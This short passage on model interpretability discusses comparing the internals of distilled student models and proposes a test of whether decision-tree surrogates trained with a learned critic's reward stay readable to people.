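No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a readable surrogate against a learned critic and then measured whether people could still follow it. Chen and colleagues did compare the internals of their student models. In the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method changed the activations much more than GAD did and left them less dependent on a few dominant dimensions. Two ways of copying the same teacher can therefore affect a model's internals differently, but this comparison doesn't show which result is easier to read.

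A fairly simple direct test would be to fit two decision trees of the same size to the same target, with one trained only to agree with the target and the other also rewarded according to a critic's score. Researchers could then give both trees to a fresh critic and ask people to use each tree to predict the target's answers on new inputs.
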